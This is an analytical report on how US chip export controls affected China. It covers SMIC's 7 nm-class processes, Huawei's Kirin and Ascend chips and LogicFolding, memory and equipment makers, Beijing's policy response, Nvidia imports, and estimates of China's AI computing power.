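Huawei's last phone processor from TSMC, the Kirin 9000 of October 2020, used a 5 nm process. Its next flagship processor, the Kirin 9000S, came from SMIC's 7 nm line and appeared in the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023. Losing TSMC therefore set Huawei back almost three years and a generation of technology. Huawei says it has since shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). Even if that figure is inflated, SMIC must have made far more than a small batch.

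SMIC made Huawei's Kirin 9030 of late 2025 on an improved process called N+3. Some reports described N+3 as a 5 nm process, but *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) puts it in the 7 nm class. According to a SemiAnalysis teardown, summarised in *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (虎嗅网, 2026), N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's 6 nm process, a refinement of 7 nm. By this measure, the Kirin 9030 was still less dense than the chip Huawei sold in 2020, which used TSMC's 5 nm process, at roughly 138 million transistors per square millimetre.

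*Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's N+3 process is 38 percent less dense overall than 18A, Intel's newest. Headlines drew attention to SMIC's lead in one measurement, the spacing of the tightest wiring, which is 32.5 nm in N+3 and 36 nm in 18A. Intel could space the wiring on the front of the chip more widely because it had moved the power wiring to the back.

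One DUV exposure can print lines about 72 nm apart, and doubling the number of lines reduces the spacing to about 36 nm. To reach 32.5 nm, SMIC has to quadruple the number. It can do this without four separate exposures by printing coarse lines, depositing a thin film over them, and etching the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. Removing the original lines then leaves two fine lines in place of each. Repeating the process on these fine lines doubles their number again. SMIC uses this method for the fins of its transistors, starting with lines 128 nm apart and ending with lines 32 nm apart.

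The extra steps leave little room for error. SemiAnalysis's microscope images show wiring trenches with sloping walls and material collected at the bottom. The Kirin 9030 also uses a lot of power. One of Apple's small, energy-saving cores is 20 percent faster than the Kirin's large core on whole-number calculations and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does about 5.4 times as much work per watt. Some of that gap comes from Apple's better designs, and a large core running at full speed always looks inefficient beside a small one. SMIC could in theory match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process in its next generation, but it would have to quadruple the lines on more layers.

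### Why AI chips suffer more than phone chips

A defect ruins more silicon when the chip is large. Paul Triolo, in American Affairs, reports that a wafer holds roughly sixty of Huawei's Ascend AI dies, which implies an area of about 850 square millimetres each, seven times that of a Kirin phone processor. If defects fall at random and 80 percent of the phone chips work, about 21 percent (0.8^7) of the Ascend dies would work on the same line.

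Estimates of the actual Ascend yield vary widely. Triolo mentions reports that fewer than ten of the sixty dies on a wafer work, but elsewhere uses an analyst's assumption that thirty do. The Financial Times figure of 40 percent, which Goujon and colleagues cited, would mean that 24 work. The choice of yield alone can therefore change an estimate of China's total AI chip output threefold.

It is also unclear who makes some of the Ascend chips. The SemiAnalysis teardown settles the question for the phone processor, where signs of quadrupled lines point to a factory without EUV, but that evidence does not show who makes the AI chips. McGuire suspects that TSMC made most of the later Ascend dies. Triolo, who disagrees with McGuire about almost everything else, also allows that some may still come from TSMC through intermediaries.

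SMIC's two advanced factories in Shanghai were each built to process about 35,000 wafers a month. Under pressure from Beijing, SMIC gives most of that capacity to Huawei, which has to divide it between chips for phones, servers and AI. Designers such as Biren and Moore Threads, which lost access to TSMC when BIS put them on the Entity List, compete for the rest. SMIC has licensed its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, according to 虎嗅网. Huawei is also equipping its own factories in Shenzhen and Dongguan, partly with ASML machines shipped in 2023 and 2024. In February 2026, Triolo expected one of these factories, PXW, to begin making 7 nm chips in small numbers by the end of the year.

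*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative Washington think tank, reports that China has several hundred DUV machines and that they can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026. AEI wants tighter limits on buying and upgrading such machines, so it has a reason to stress what they can do. The claim also covers only printing, and Huawei needs good yields and enough memory to turn dies into working AI chips.

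### LogicFolding

In late May 2026 He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, announced a technique called LogicFolding at a conference in Shanghai. Huawei puts part of the circuit on a second die and bonds it to the first with millions of tiny vertical connections, instead of making the transistors smaller. It aims to use the technique to reach a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to All About Industries' *Huawei folds chips, Huang slows down the enthusiasm*.

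Folding a circuit into layers shortens its wires. A longer wire has more resistance and more capacitance, so the delay along a plain wire grows with the square of its length. If a designer folds a square block of circuitry into two layers, each with half the area, its sides become 29 percent shorter and a signal crosses it in half the time. Engineers write this delay as the Greek letter tau, and Huawei calls its approach the Tau Scaling Law.

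The first LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out on 7 September 2026 and folds less logic than the term "LogicFolding" suggests. Photographs in 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) show one die for logic and another for cache, the fast memory located close to a processor's cores. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, likens the design to the stacked cache that AMD has sold since 2022. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, also questions how much logic Huawei actually stacks.

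Huawei claims that density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, or about 54 percent. But the chip has two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, while the Kirin 9030S had a single die of 122. If Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, the layers average just 119 million per square millimetre. In *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim*, a post on a chip industry forum, Nenni also objects to how Huawei calculates density.

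Huawei's claims about the bonding are more impressive. It says the connections are 1.5 micrometres apart, which Futurum's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel* calls significant if true. A die of this size has room for about 54 million connections at that spacing. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei LogicFolding* (2026) reports that Huawei claims more than 50 million, so the two claims are consistent, though both come from the company.

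Huawei also says the new chip's AI unit uses 66 percent less power than its predecessor's at equal performance, and its graphics unit 58 percent less. Shorter wires may explain some of this. Moving the cache to a second die also makes room for more calculating units, which can then run more slowly and at a lower voltage. Two units running at half speed and 80 percent of the voltage do the same work as one at full speed and voltage, using about 64 percent of the power. So large savings don't prove that SMIC's transistors have improved.

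Outside specialists mostly see good engineering with few new ideas. Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, finds "little new" in it and names heat removal and the quality of Chinese design software as the main unknowns. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called it a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which has worked on stacking for nearly a decade, according to Nenni. SemiAnalysis points out that the best stacked chips on sale already exceed Huawei's density target for 2031. The brokerage Bernstein is more enthusiastic, calling the chip an underrated advance and estimating that Huawei's lag behind Apple has shrunk from four years to three.

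Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) notes that if Huawei could make 1.4 nm chips in volume, it would overturn the industry's belief that mass production at 5 nm and below requires EUV. Stacking doesn't overturn that belief, because the transistors stay in the 7 nm class. It also uses twice as much silicon per chip, a serious drawback for a company short of wafers, although one analyst of the photographs thinks the cache die comes from SMIC's older N+2 line. Stacking is easier in a phone chip that draws a few watts than in an AI chip that draws hundreds, because the heat from both layers has to escape through the same area.

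### Memory

CXMT is the only company in mainland China with a well-documented route to making high-bandwidth memory in quantity, according to Triolo. He expected it to produce mainly the older HBM2 and HBM2E in 2026, with small amounts of the newer HBM3. CXMT plans to start up its Shanghai stacking plant by late 2026, about a year later than Dylan Patel had expected.

The risk of failure compounds as memory layers are stacked. If each layer has a 95 percent chance of surviving assembly, only 66 percent of eight-layer stacks will work. Triolo therefore warns against forecasts that treat CXMT's capacity to make memory wafers as capacity to make finished high-bandwidth memory. A useful estimate also has to account for how many stacks the company can assemble and how many pass a customer's tests.

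CXMT has made more progress in ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis found CXMT's chips in a version of the Huawei phone with the Kirin 9030, so they are good enough for an expensive product. CXMT planned to raise about $4.2 billion on the stock market for better production lines and new memory types. It will not spend any of that money on American machines, which it has been unable to get since January 2025.

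In early 2026 Huawei was still using high-bandwidth memory it had bought from South Korean companies before the ban. Triolo did not expect Chinese production to grow substantially until early 2027, so Huawei would have to rely on its stock until then. In October 2026 Xu Songyu, a Huawei chip executive, said the company was also short of ordinary working memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Memory was scarce worldwide, so the controls may not be the main cause of that shortage.

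YMTC, which makes storage memory, faced a more sudden cutoff. American companies withdrew their engineers in October 2022, and BIS put YMTC on the Entity List that December. If the aim was to close YMTC's most advanced plants, as Gregory Allen inferred, the cutoff failed. Triolo reports that YMTC replaced American suppliers with the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura, has one advanced production line that uses only Chinese machines, and plans to equip its third factory the same way.

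Storage memory suited this response because its makers raise a chip's capacity mainly by stacking more layers and etching deep holes through them, so they depend less on the finest lithography than processor makers do. Chinese toolmakers were already fairly strong in etching. But YMTC has not published the yield or cost of its all-Chinese line, so outsiders cannot tell whether the line is a commercial success or only keeps the company in business at high cost.

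### Equipment

AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024, and Naura says it has installed about 3,000. Both are company figures that include chambers on older production lines, and one machine can contain several chambers. AMEC advertises its equipment for chips at "5 nm and beyond". News reports in 2025 that TSMC had stopped using Chinese tools in its 2 nm factories give some outside support for the equipment's quality, since they imply that TSMC had used such tools before.

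The most heavily promoted newcomer is SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei and money from the Shenzhen government. Before a trade fair in October 2025, rumours spread that it would unveil a breakthrough in EUV, but it showed software for designing circuit boards instead. SiCarrier says that most advanced Chinese factories are using or testing its tools. An executive at another equipment maker told Triolo that SiCarrier's claims about orders were "wildly exaggerated" and that, as far as he knew, neither SMIC nor Hua Hong had adopted any of its tools.

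Progress in lithography has been much slower. SMEE was supposed to finish China's first 28 nm immersion DUV machine in late 2022, but SMIC did not receive such a machine until the summer of 2025. By early 2026 SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a state-backed company that SiCarrier half owns. Triolo tentatively assumes mass production in mid-to-late 2027. SMIC can wait because it has already bought enough ASML machines for the most demanding layers of its 7 nm chips, but it still needs ASML's help to maintain them.

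EUV is harder still because lenses absorb the light, so the machine has to use extremely precise mirrors in a vacuum. The tin that produces the light can contaminate those mirrors. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese prototype could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. People in the industry told Triolo they had seen no independent proof that it could generate even the light. A factory would also need suitable light-sensitive materials, nearly flawless masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and machines to draw them. IMS of Austria and NuFlare of Japan lead the market for mask-drawing machines, and Triolo found no comparable Chinese rival. In Triolo's most optimistic scenario, small numbers of EUV-made chips appear in 2027, but Reuters' sources expected none before 2030.

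### Which bottlenecks remain

Chinese firms have dealt with each restriction differently.

| Bottleneck | Response | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's factories | SMIC makes Huawei's phone chips and some of its AI chips | Design-out, with lower quality and volume |
| EUV for 7 nm chips | SMIC multiplies DUV patterns | Design-around, with more steps and defects |
| Density beyond 7 nm | Huawei stacks dies | Partial design-around, so far in phones |
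| Etching and deposition machines | Factories buy from AMEC and Naura | Design-out, well advanced |
| Equipment for storage memory | YMTC builds all-Chinese lines | Design-out, at unknown cost |
| DUV machines | Factories rely on ASML while SMIC tests a Chinese machine | Design-out, at the testing stage |
| High-bandwidth memory | Huawei uses its stocks while CXMT starts production | Still mostly blocked |
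| EUV machines | A Huawei-led group works on a prototype | Still blocked |
| Design software | Listed firms obtain Western programs through resellers | Diversion, with little replacement |

The entry on software is based on Triolo's claim that Huawei's chip subsidiary can get even the most advanced Western programs on a secondary market. Hutcheson thinks Chinese design software may have improved a lot but doesn't know how much.

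### Has the chokepoint strategy failed?

Triolo says that Chinese toolmakers gained from the loss of American machines, because factories had to put Chinese ones into production, and the toolmakers learned things there that they could not have learned in a laboratory. He expects them to apply this experience with memory chips to processors, which are harder to make. One unnamed insider called the switch to Chinese machines the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". Triolo concludes that Washington can now slow Chinese toolmakers only by letting American companies compete with them again.

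The evidence for this is good in etching, deposition and storage memory but much weaker elsewhere, and some of the contrary evidence comes from Triolo himself. He calls high-bandwidth memory one of the main limits on Huawei's plans, describes Ascend yields as low and doubts that Chinese AI companies can move away from Nvidia in 2026. Experience with etching machines helps with quadruple patterning with DUV, but not with polishing EUV mirrors. The history of CoCom had suggested the same split.

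Triolo replies that comparing single chips misses the point, because Huawei can link many weaker processors into one system. That may be a good answer on performance, but each extra processor needs another large die from SMIC and more memory, which is scarce. This puts more pressure on the remaining bottlenecks.

The two sides disagree less about what SMIC can do now. Triolo refuses to use SemiAnalysis's data because he thinks the firm has an interest in showing that controls work. Yet he judged in February 2026 that SMIC could make chips on a process close to TSMC's 6 nm, and SemiAnalysis found almost exactly that in June. AEI also agrees that Chinese factories are getting near-frontier results from old machines, but it draws the opposite conclusion, that those machines should be restricted too.

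The controls did not stop Chinese companies from making advanced chips, but in 2026 they were still keeping those chips scarce and expensive. Triolo proposes reopening equipment sales, but American companies could not simply win back their old customers. He reports that Beijing has informally told factories to buy half their new machines from Chinese suppliers.

### The September 2026 headlines

In September 2026 several outlets reported that US controls had helped China clear its supply-chain chokepoints. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* traces the claim to Morgan Stanley figures that the South China Morning Post had reported. The investment bank examined 229 companies that went public on Shanghai's technology-focused Star Market between 2022 and 2026. Fewer than one in ten of the companies that listed in 2022 worked on products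 for which China depended on foreign suppliers. In 2026 the share was about one in five, or 21 companies, 19 of which had close ties to the chip industry.

These figures measure where investors put their money, not which bottlenecks Chinese firms have overcome. A company may go public because it needs cash to solve a problem. CXMT's share sale, for example, was meant to help pay for high-bandwidth memory that it could not yet make in quantity. Chinese officials also influence which companies may list, so the share could double because they favoured chip firms. The series begins in the year of the country-wide controls, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. The figures are reasonable evidence that more capital is going into substitutes, but they cannot show how much of that money the controls attracted or what it has achieved.

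### What company histories leave out

Successes are much easier to find than failures because companies publicize new processors, as Huawei does with launch events, but don't announce that they have abandoned a lithography project. Some reported successes are also false. In late 2025, news outlets reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would order $5.7 billion of Huawei's Ascend chips, but according to Triolo this was untrue.

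Chinese chipmakers' progress is also getting harder for outsiders to see. In 2024 the Chinese chip industry association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners, and in October 2025 Beijing put the teardown company TechInsights on its own blacklist. Chris Clague of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, whose commentary appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美国的对华出口限制，已经失效？* (2026), thinks the controls have missed their original aims and counts this growing secrecy among their drawbacks, because it makes Chinese progress harder to judge. Anyone can still buy a Huawei phone and take it apart, but AI servers are harder to obtain and factory machines harder still. The best evidence is therefore about phones, which matter the least of the three to US policy.

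None of these histories shows what the companies would have done without the controls. The nearest comparison for Huawei is Xiaomi, another Chinese phone maker, which can still order from TSMC and gets its processors made at 3 nm. Huawei had a stronger chip design team and would probably be using at least as good a process today if it had kept access to TSMC. Without the controls, SMIC would have lacked its most important customer for 7 nm chips and much of its reason to develop N+3.

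## How Chinese state institutions responded

The Chinese state wanted a domestic chip industry long before the US imposed its chip export controls. In 2014 the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with ten priority sectors. CSIS estimates public funding for chips since then at $150 billion. The target was for Chinese suppliers to meet 70 percent of domestic chip demand by the end of 2025, but they met about 30 percent.

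*Semiconductors*, a study of Chinese-language sources for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025), reports that chips were the only one of the ten sectors to miss its targets. The US controls can explain only part of the shortfall, although some analysts take it as proof that the controls worked. The state had money and targets before 2022, but CSIS says that Chinese equipment was still selling poorly in 2021, before the country-wide controls, because few domestic chipmakers wanted it.

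### More money under tighter control

The Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan for its first phase in 2014 and 204 billion, almost half as much again, for its second in 2019. American Affairs reports that the third phase, launched in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), about as much as the first two together. The second phase began five months after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, so only the first clearly predates the main US controls. That leaves no earlier trend for judging whether the controls accelerated the fund's growth.

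The size of the fund is also a poor guide to what chip companies receive. Duchâtel and colleagues report that local governments provide most of the capital, often by buying stakes in promising companies as a venture capitalist would. Paul Triolo, in American Affairs, says the third phase paid out slowly because corruption scandals at the fund had made officials cautious. In late 2025 Beijing launched another fund for early investments in "hard tech". It may eventually mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan and will hold its stakes for 15 to 20 years. Because it also covers AI and other fields, only part of the money will reach chipmakers.

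Beijing also centralised control. In March 2023, five months after the country-wide controls, the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission above the ministries. The controls may not have been the cause, because party reorganisations often follow a party congress and one had met in October 2022. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang now has overall charge of chip policy. He works mainly through the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. His own office opened only in 2025 and took time to establish its authority. The third phase of the Big Fund reduced the role of local governments and concentrated on a few large companies, including SMIC, Hua Hong and YMTC. Beijing also plans to merge hundreds of equipment and materials suppliers into about a dozen.

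The most unusual change is that Huawei now coordinates about 2,000 companies across the supply chain and some 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to be about 70 percent self-sufficient by 2028. Huawei is well placed to coordinate this work because it designs chips, puts them in its own phones and servers, and is now equipping factories. It can tell a toolmaker what a machine has to do and then place an order. Soviet industry lacked such links between suppliers and users.

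Huawei's role is also hard to explain without the controls. Until 2020, TSMC made Huawei's best chips, so the company had little reason to organise a Chinese supply chain. As Huawei has gained power, other chip companies have complained that it poaches their engineers, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the Big Fund, thinks Huawei has too much influence. Triolo describes an industry splitting into one bloc around Huawei and another around SMIC, which could mean that both pay to develop the same machines.

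### How a preference became guaranteed demand

Before the controls, SMIC and other large chipmakers preferred American machines and gave Chinese suppliers few chances, according to a Reuters report relayed by StratNews Global. This made commercial sense. For example, if a production line earned $1 billion a year, a Chinese etching machine that cost $1 million less than a foreign one but reduced the line's output by 0.5 percent would save the factory $1 million and lose it $5 million in the first year. Without orders, the toolmaker could not learn from a working factory how to fix the machine.

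Export controls add the risk that the foreign supplier will have to withdraw its parts and engineers. If that would cost the factory $50 million, the Chinese machine becomes the better choice once the chance of a cutoff in that year exceeds 8 percent. If Washington has already banned the foreign machine, the factory may have no choice but the Chinese one. The Chinese toolmaker then gets revenue and, more importantly, fault reports from engineers who use the machine every day. If the toolmaker can reduce the loss of output below 0.1 percent, its machine is cheaper even with no risk of a cutoff, so lifting the controls at that point would not bring the customer back to the foreign supplier.

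The state has since made many of these purchases compulsory. In December 2025 Reuters reported, in a story carried by GDN Online, that companies seeking approval to build or expand a chip factory had to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. The rule is unpublished, and officials enforce it by checking procurement tenders. According to Infrastructure Brief, they normally reject applications below 50 percent but are more lenient with advanced production lines, for which fewer Chinese machines exist. These lines are also the ones that matter most to US policy.

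Similar rules apply to chip buyers. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecommunications companies to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Shanghai tried out a requirement that half the chips in state-funded computing projects be domestic, and Beijing later extended it nationwide. In November 2025 Reuters reported that state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

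One of Reuters' sources credited the equipment rule with speeding up the progress of Naura, whose etching machines were by then running on 14 nm production lines (MyInd's *China pushes chip self-reliance with 50% domestic equipment rule*). Sales figures are weaker evidence of this. Fudzilla (2025) reports that Naura's revenue rose 30 percent and AMEC's 44 percent in the first half of 2025, but Reuters' sources said officials had imposed the 50 percent rule only "in recent months", so most of that growth probably came before it.

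Progress in lithography is also easy to overstate. State-linked organisations placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and components in 2025, but most must have been for parts or simpler equipment. The orders were worth about 850 million yuan in total, an average of about 2 million yuan (less than $300,000) each, whereas an advanced lithography machine costs tens of millions of dollars.

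The 50 percent rule complicates the argument that US controls gave Chinese toolmakers their customers. If the controls had been enough to change factories' preferences, Beijing would not have needed a quota three years later. Reuters reports that the rule leads factories to choose Chinese machines even when they could still buy foreign ones.

*YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that YMTC plans to exceed the quota by buying up to 70 percent of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers. But YMTC cannot buy American machines, so its choice is weak evidence of what other factories would do. Wang describes 70 percent as a substantial increase over YMTC's existing factories, which is hard to reconcile with Triolo's report that the company would equip its third factory entirely with Chinese machines.

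### Why Beijing turned down Nvidia's chips

When Washington let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China, Beijing could decide for the first time since 2022 whether to allow the purchases, and it limited them. On 31 July 2025, soon after the H20 became available again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China. The ban in state-funded data centres followed in November.

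Beijing was equally cautious about the much stronger H200. Under a plan reported in July 2026, companies had to state how many they wanted and why, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

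Two people quoted in a Reuters report said about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. The size of the stockpile is uncertain because it would be worth $15 billion at $25,000 a chip, but Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips and has not said why or whether the halt is permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

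Chinese commentators mostly justify the limits by the risk of relying on a supplier that Washington controls. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, compared this reliance to building a house on someone else's foundation. Zhang Xin, a specialist in digital law, warned that Washington could tighten the rules again or press Nvidia to stop selling. The halt and resumption of H20 sales within a few months made that fear reasonable. Zhang also conceded that H20 imports could temporarily slow the switch to Chinese chips, which is what American supporters of the sales hope for.

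Beijing divided the market by task. It wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips, but it let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weaker. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) say the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while pursuing self-sufficiency. This policy gets China the American chips it most needs and reserves the work that Huawei's chips can already do for Huawei.

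This undermines Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to make Chinese developers addicted to American technology, because the plan assumed they would be free to buy it. Jensen Huang was right that Chinese companies would buy American chips if they could. By the end of October, the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no US licence, at a list price of over $35 billion. But this dependence gives Washington little leverage if Beijing can limit it whenever Chinese chips are good enough.

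Beijing's caution helps those who want to deny China computing power. The Chinese government has kept chips in a Hong Kong warehouse, where its own developers cannot use them to train models.

### Minerals as a counterweight

China also restricts exports that American industry needs. Since August 2023, it has required licences to export gallium and germanium, which are used in chips and military electronics. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned most sales of both metals, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

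In 2025 Washington twice gave up a chip control in exchange for minerals. In one case, it had restricted sales of chip design software to China in May, and China was holding back rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. In July Washington lifted the restrictions, and Beijing agreed to speed up rare earth shipments.

Two months later BIS issued its rule on the majority-owned affiliates of listed companies. Beijing replied on 9 October with new rare-earth controls. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* explains that these controls included China's own version of the affiliates rule and that the Ministry of Commerce had never applied its export controls outside China until then. After Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, each side suspended its new measures for a year, and China also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium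 and antimony.

The affiliates rule was a sensible fix for a real loophole, but US officials had just seen in the software episode how effective a threat to rare-earth supplies could be, and they had good reason to expect a similar response. A control that Washington has to withdraw under pressure is badly calibrated, even if it would have worked on its target companies.

The threat did not stop every new control. *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting the minerals. BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026 anyway. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the rule "runs counter to the consensus". Beijing could have restored its mineral ban by letting the suspension expire on 27 November.

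Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that Beijing instead extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports until 27 January 2027. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) note that this roughly matches the timing of the trade truce. BIS's suspension of the affiliates rule runs until 10 January, so Beijing will know Washington's decision before it has to make its own. A ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

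Beijing may have held back because a mineral ban has the same weakness as a chip ban. Every threat gives foreign buyers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, so China has more leverage if it seldom carries its threats out.

### Does the state waste the money?

State direction has produced a lot of duplication. Local governments in Hefei, Wuhan, Wuxi and other cities built overlapping clusters of chip factories. In January 2026 Zhejiang became the latest of several local governments to back advanced chips, with a five-year plan to design and make them at 7 to 3 nm. When a compulsory purchase leaves a factory with an inferior machine, the factory also makes fewer good chips.

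Duchâtel and colleagues disagree about what this waste means. The introduction to their study calls the excess capacity "intentional inefficiency", which Beijing tolerates until the weaker companies fail and the survivors can compete worldwide. In a later chapter, Jeremy Chang describes it as a by-product of competition between local governments that Beijing did not necessarily want. Chang's account fits the recent mergers and the reduced role of local governments better. Either way, a government willing to overpay for years can still end up with a few strong toolmakers, although China's record in chips, where it met less than half of its 2025 target, is a reason for doubt.

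The controls may also have made Chinese spending less productive. Li Xianjun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, complains that Chinese policy focuses too much on the bottlenecks Washington created and should do more to make Chinese companies competitive. Money spent on reproducing a machine ASML already sells cannot be spent on a new product. Supporters of the controls could fairly count this less productive spending as a benefit, even if Chinese factories buy more Chinese machines as a result.

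### Acceleration or continuation

Beijing was committed to self-reliance before the controls, but the controls may still have sped up its efforts. The table compares policy before 2019 with policy in 2026.

| Area | Before 2019 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund | 139 billion yuan in its first phase | 344 billion yuan in its third |
| Factory equipment | Targets for the domestic share, but few orders | Half of new machines must be Chinese |
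| AI chips | Companies free to buy from Nvidia | Government approval to import H200s, and no foreign chips in state-funded data centres |
| Coordination | Industry ministry and local governments | Ding Xuexiang, the NDRC and Huawei |

The case that the controls accelerated China's push for self-reliance is strongest on demand for Chinese products. Nvidia still dominated AI chip sales in China in 2022, seven years after Made in China 2025, and Beijing had done little to prevent it. Beijing may have been waiting until Huawei had a chip worth buying, but that would not explain why it also wanted factories to use Chinese equipment when they could still get better foreign machines, unless it expected to lose access to those as well.

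The case for continuation rests partly on Duchâtel and colleagues' finding that Chinese analysts broadly agree China would keep to its course even if Washington relaxed the controls. Those analysts write under censorship, in a country that discourages frank discussion with foreigners. Their view also concerns policy in 2025, when years of restrictions might already have made self-reliance irreversible. The electronics plan for 2026–30, which puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first (Chi 2026, *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*), is similarly limited as evidence because it too followed years of restrictions.

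Simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead in either direction. CSIS says that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but the country-wide rules were in force for only the last twelve weeks of that year. CSIS assumes that US officials expected China to increase its efforts, and doubts only whether they foresaw how much or how quickly.

Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites a Chinese brokerage, Orient Securities, which says that leading AI developers plan to adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster because of the latest tightening of US controls, the remote access rule. These are only plans so far, and the brokerage profits when investors are enthusiastic. If orders for these chips rise sharply in 2027 among developers that used to rent chips abroad, but not among those that never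 did, the rule will be the most likely cause.

If Chinese toolmakers gained as much ground in machines that Washington never restricted as in those it did, state policy or better products would explain the gains more easily than the controls. If factories that can still buy foreign machines chose Chinese ones for well over half of their equipment, that would show that the tools now sell on their merits. An internal draft of the 50 percent rule from before October 2022 would suggest that the rule continued existing policy, while minutes in which officials proposed it as an answer to the US controls would suggest that the controls accelerated that policy.

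Much of the necessary evidence probably exists already. To enforce the 50 percent rule, officials collect tenders that list what each factory planned to buy. Comparing these with older tenders could show when factories began to favor domestic machines over foreign ones, and whether this started with the US controls or only when Beijing imposed the rule.

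## Estimates of China's computing power

Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a full count of the AI chips that Chinese companies can use, so analysts estimate the number from company accounts, factory capacity, court cases and satellite images. Recent estimates put Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 4 percent of American output, but total US computing power at only five to seven times China's. The gap in total computing power is smaller because Chinese companies also import, smuggle and rent chips.

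### Converting chips to one unit

Most analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, because Nvidia's newest processors do several times the work of those from 2022 and a simple count would be misleading. For each type of chip, they divide its peak speed in 8-bit calculations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiply by the number of chips. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so 1.5 million H20s equal about 224,000 H100s.

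Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support the H100's 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares the chips' 16-bit speeds and counts a 910C as about 0.77 of an H100. DeepSeek's researchers found that in practice it performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire.

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, measures computing power in units of Nvidia's newer B300 and treats one B300 as equal to about 3.8 H100s. Conversions between the two units are approximate because the B300 gains most in 4-bit calculations, which the H100 does not support.

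### Adding up the sources

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies had acquired or could rent by about the start of 2026.

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
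| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

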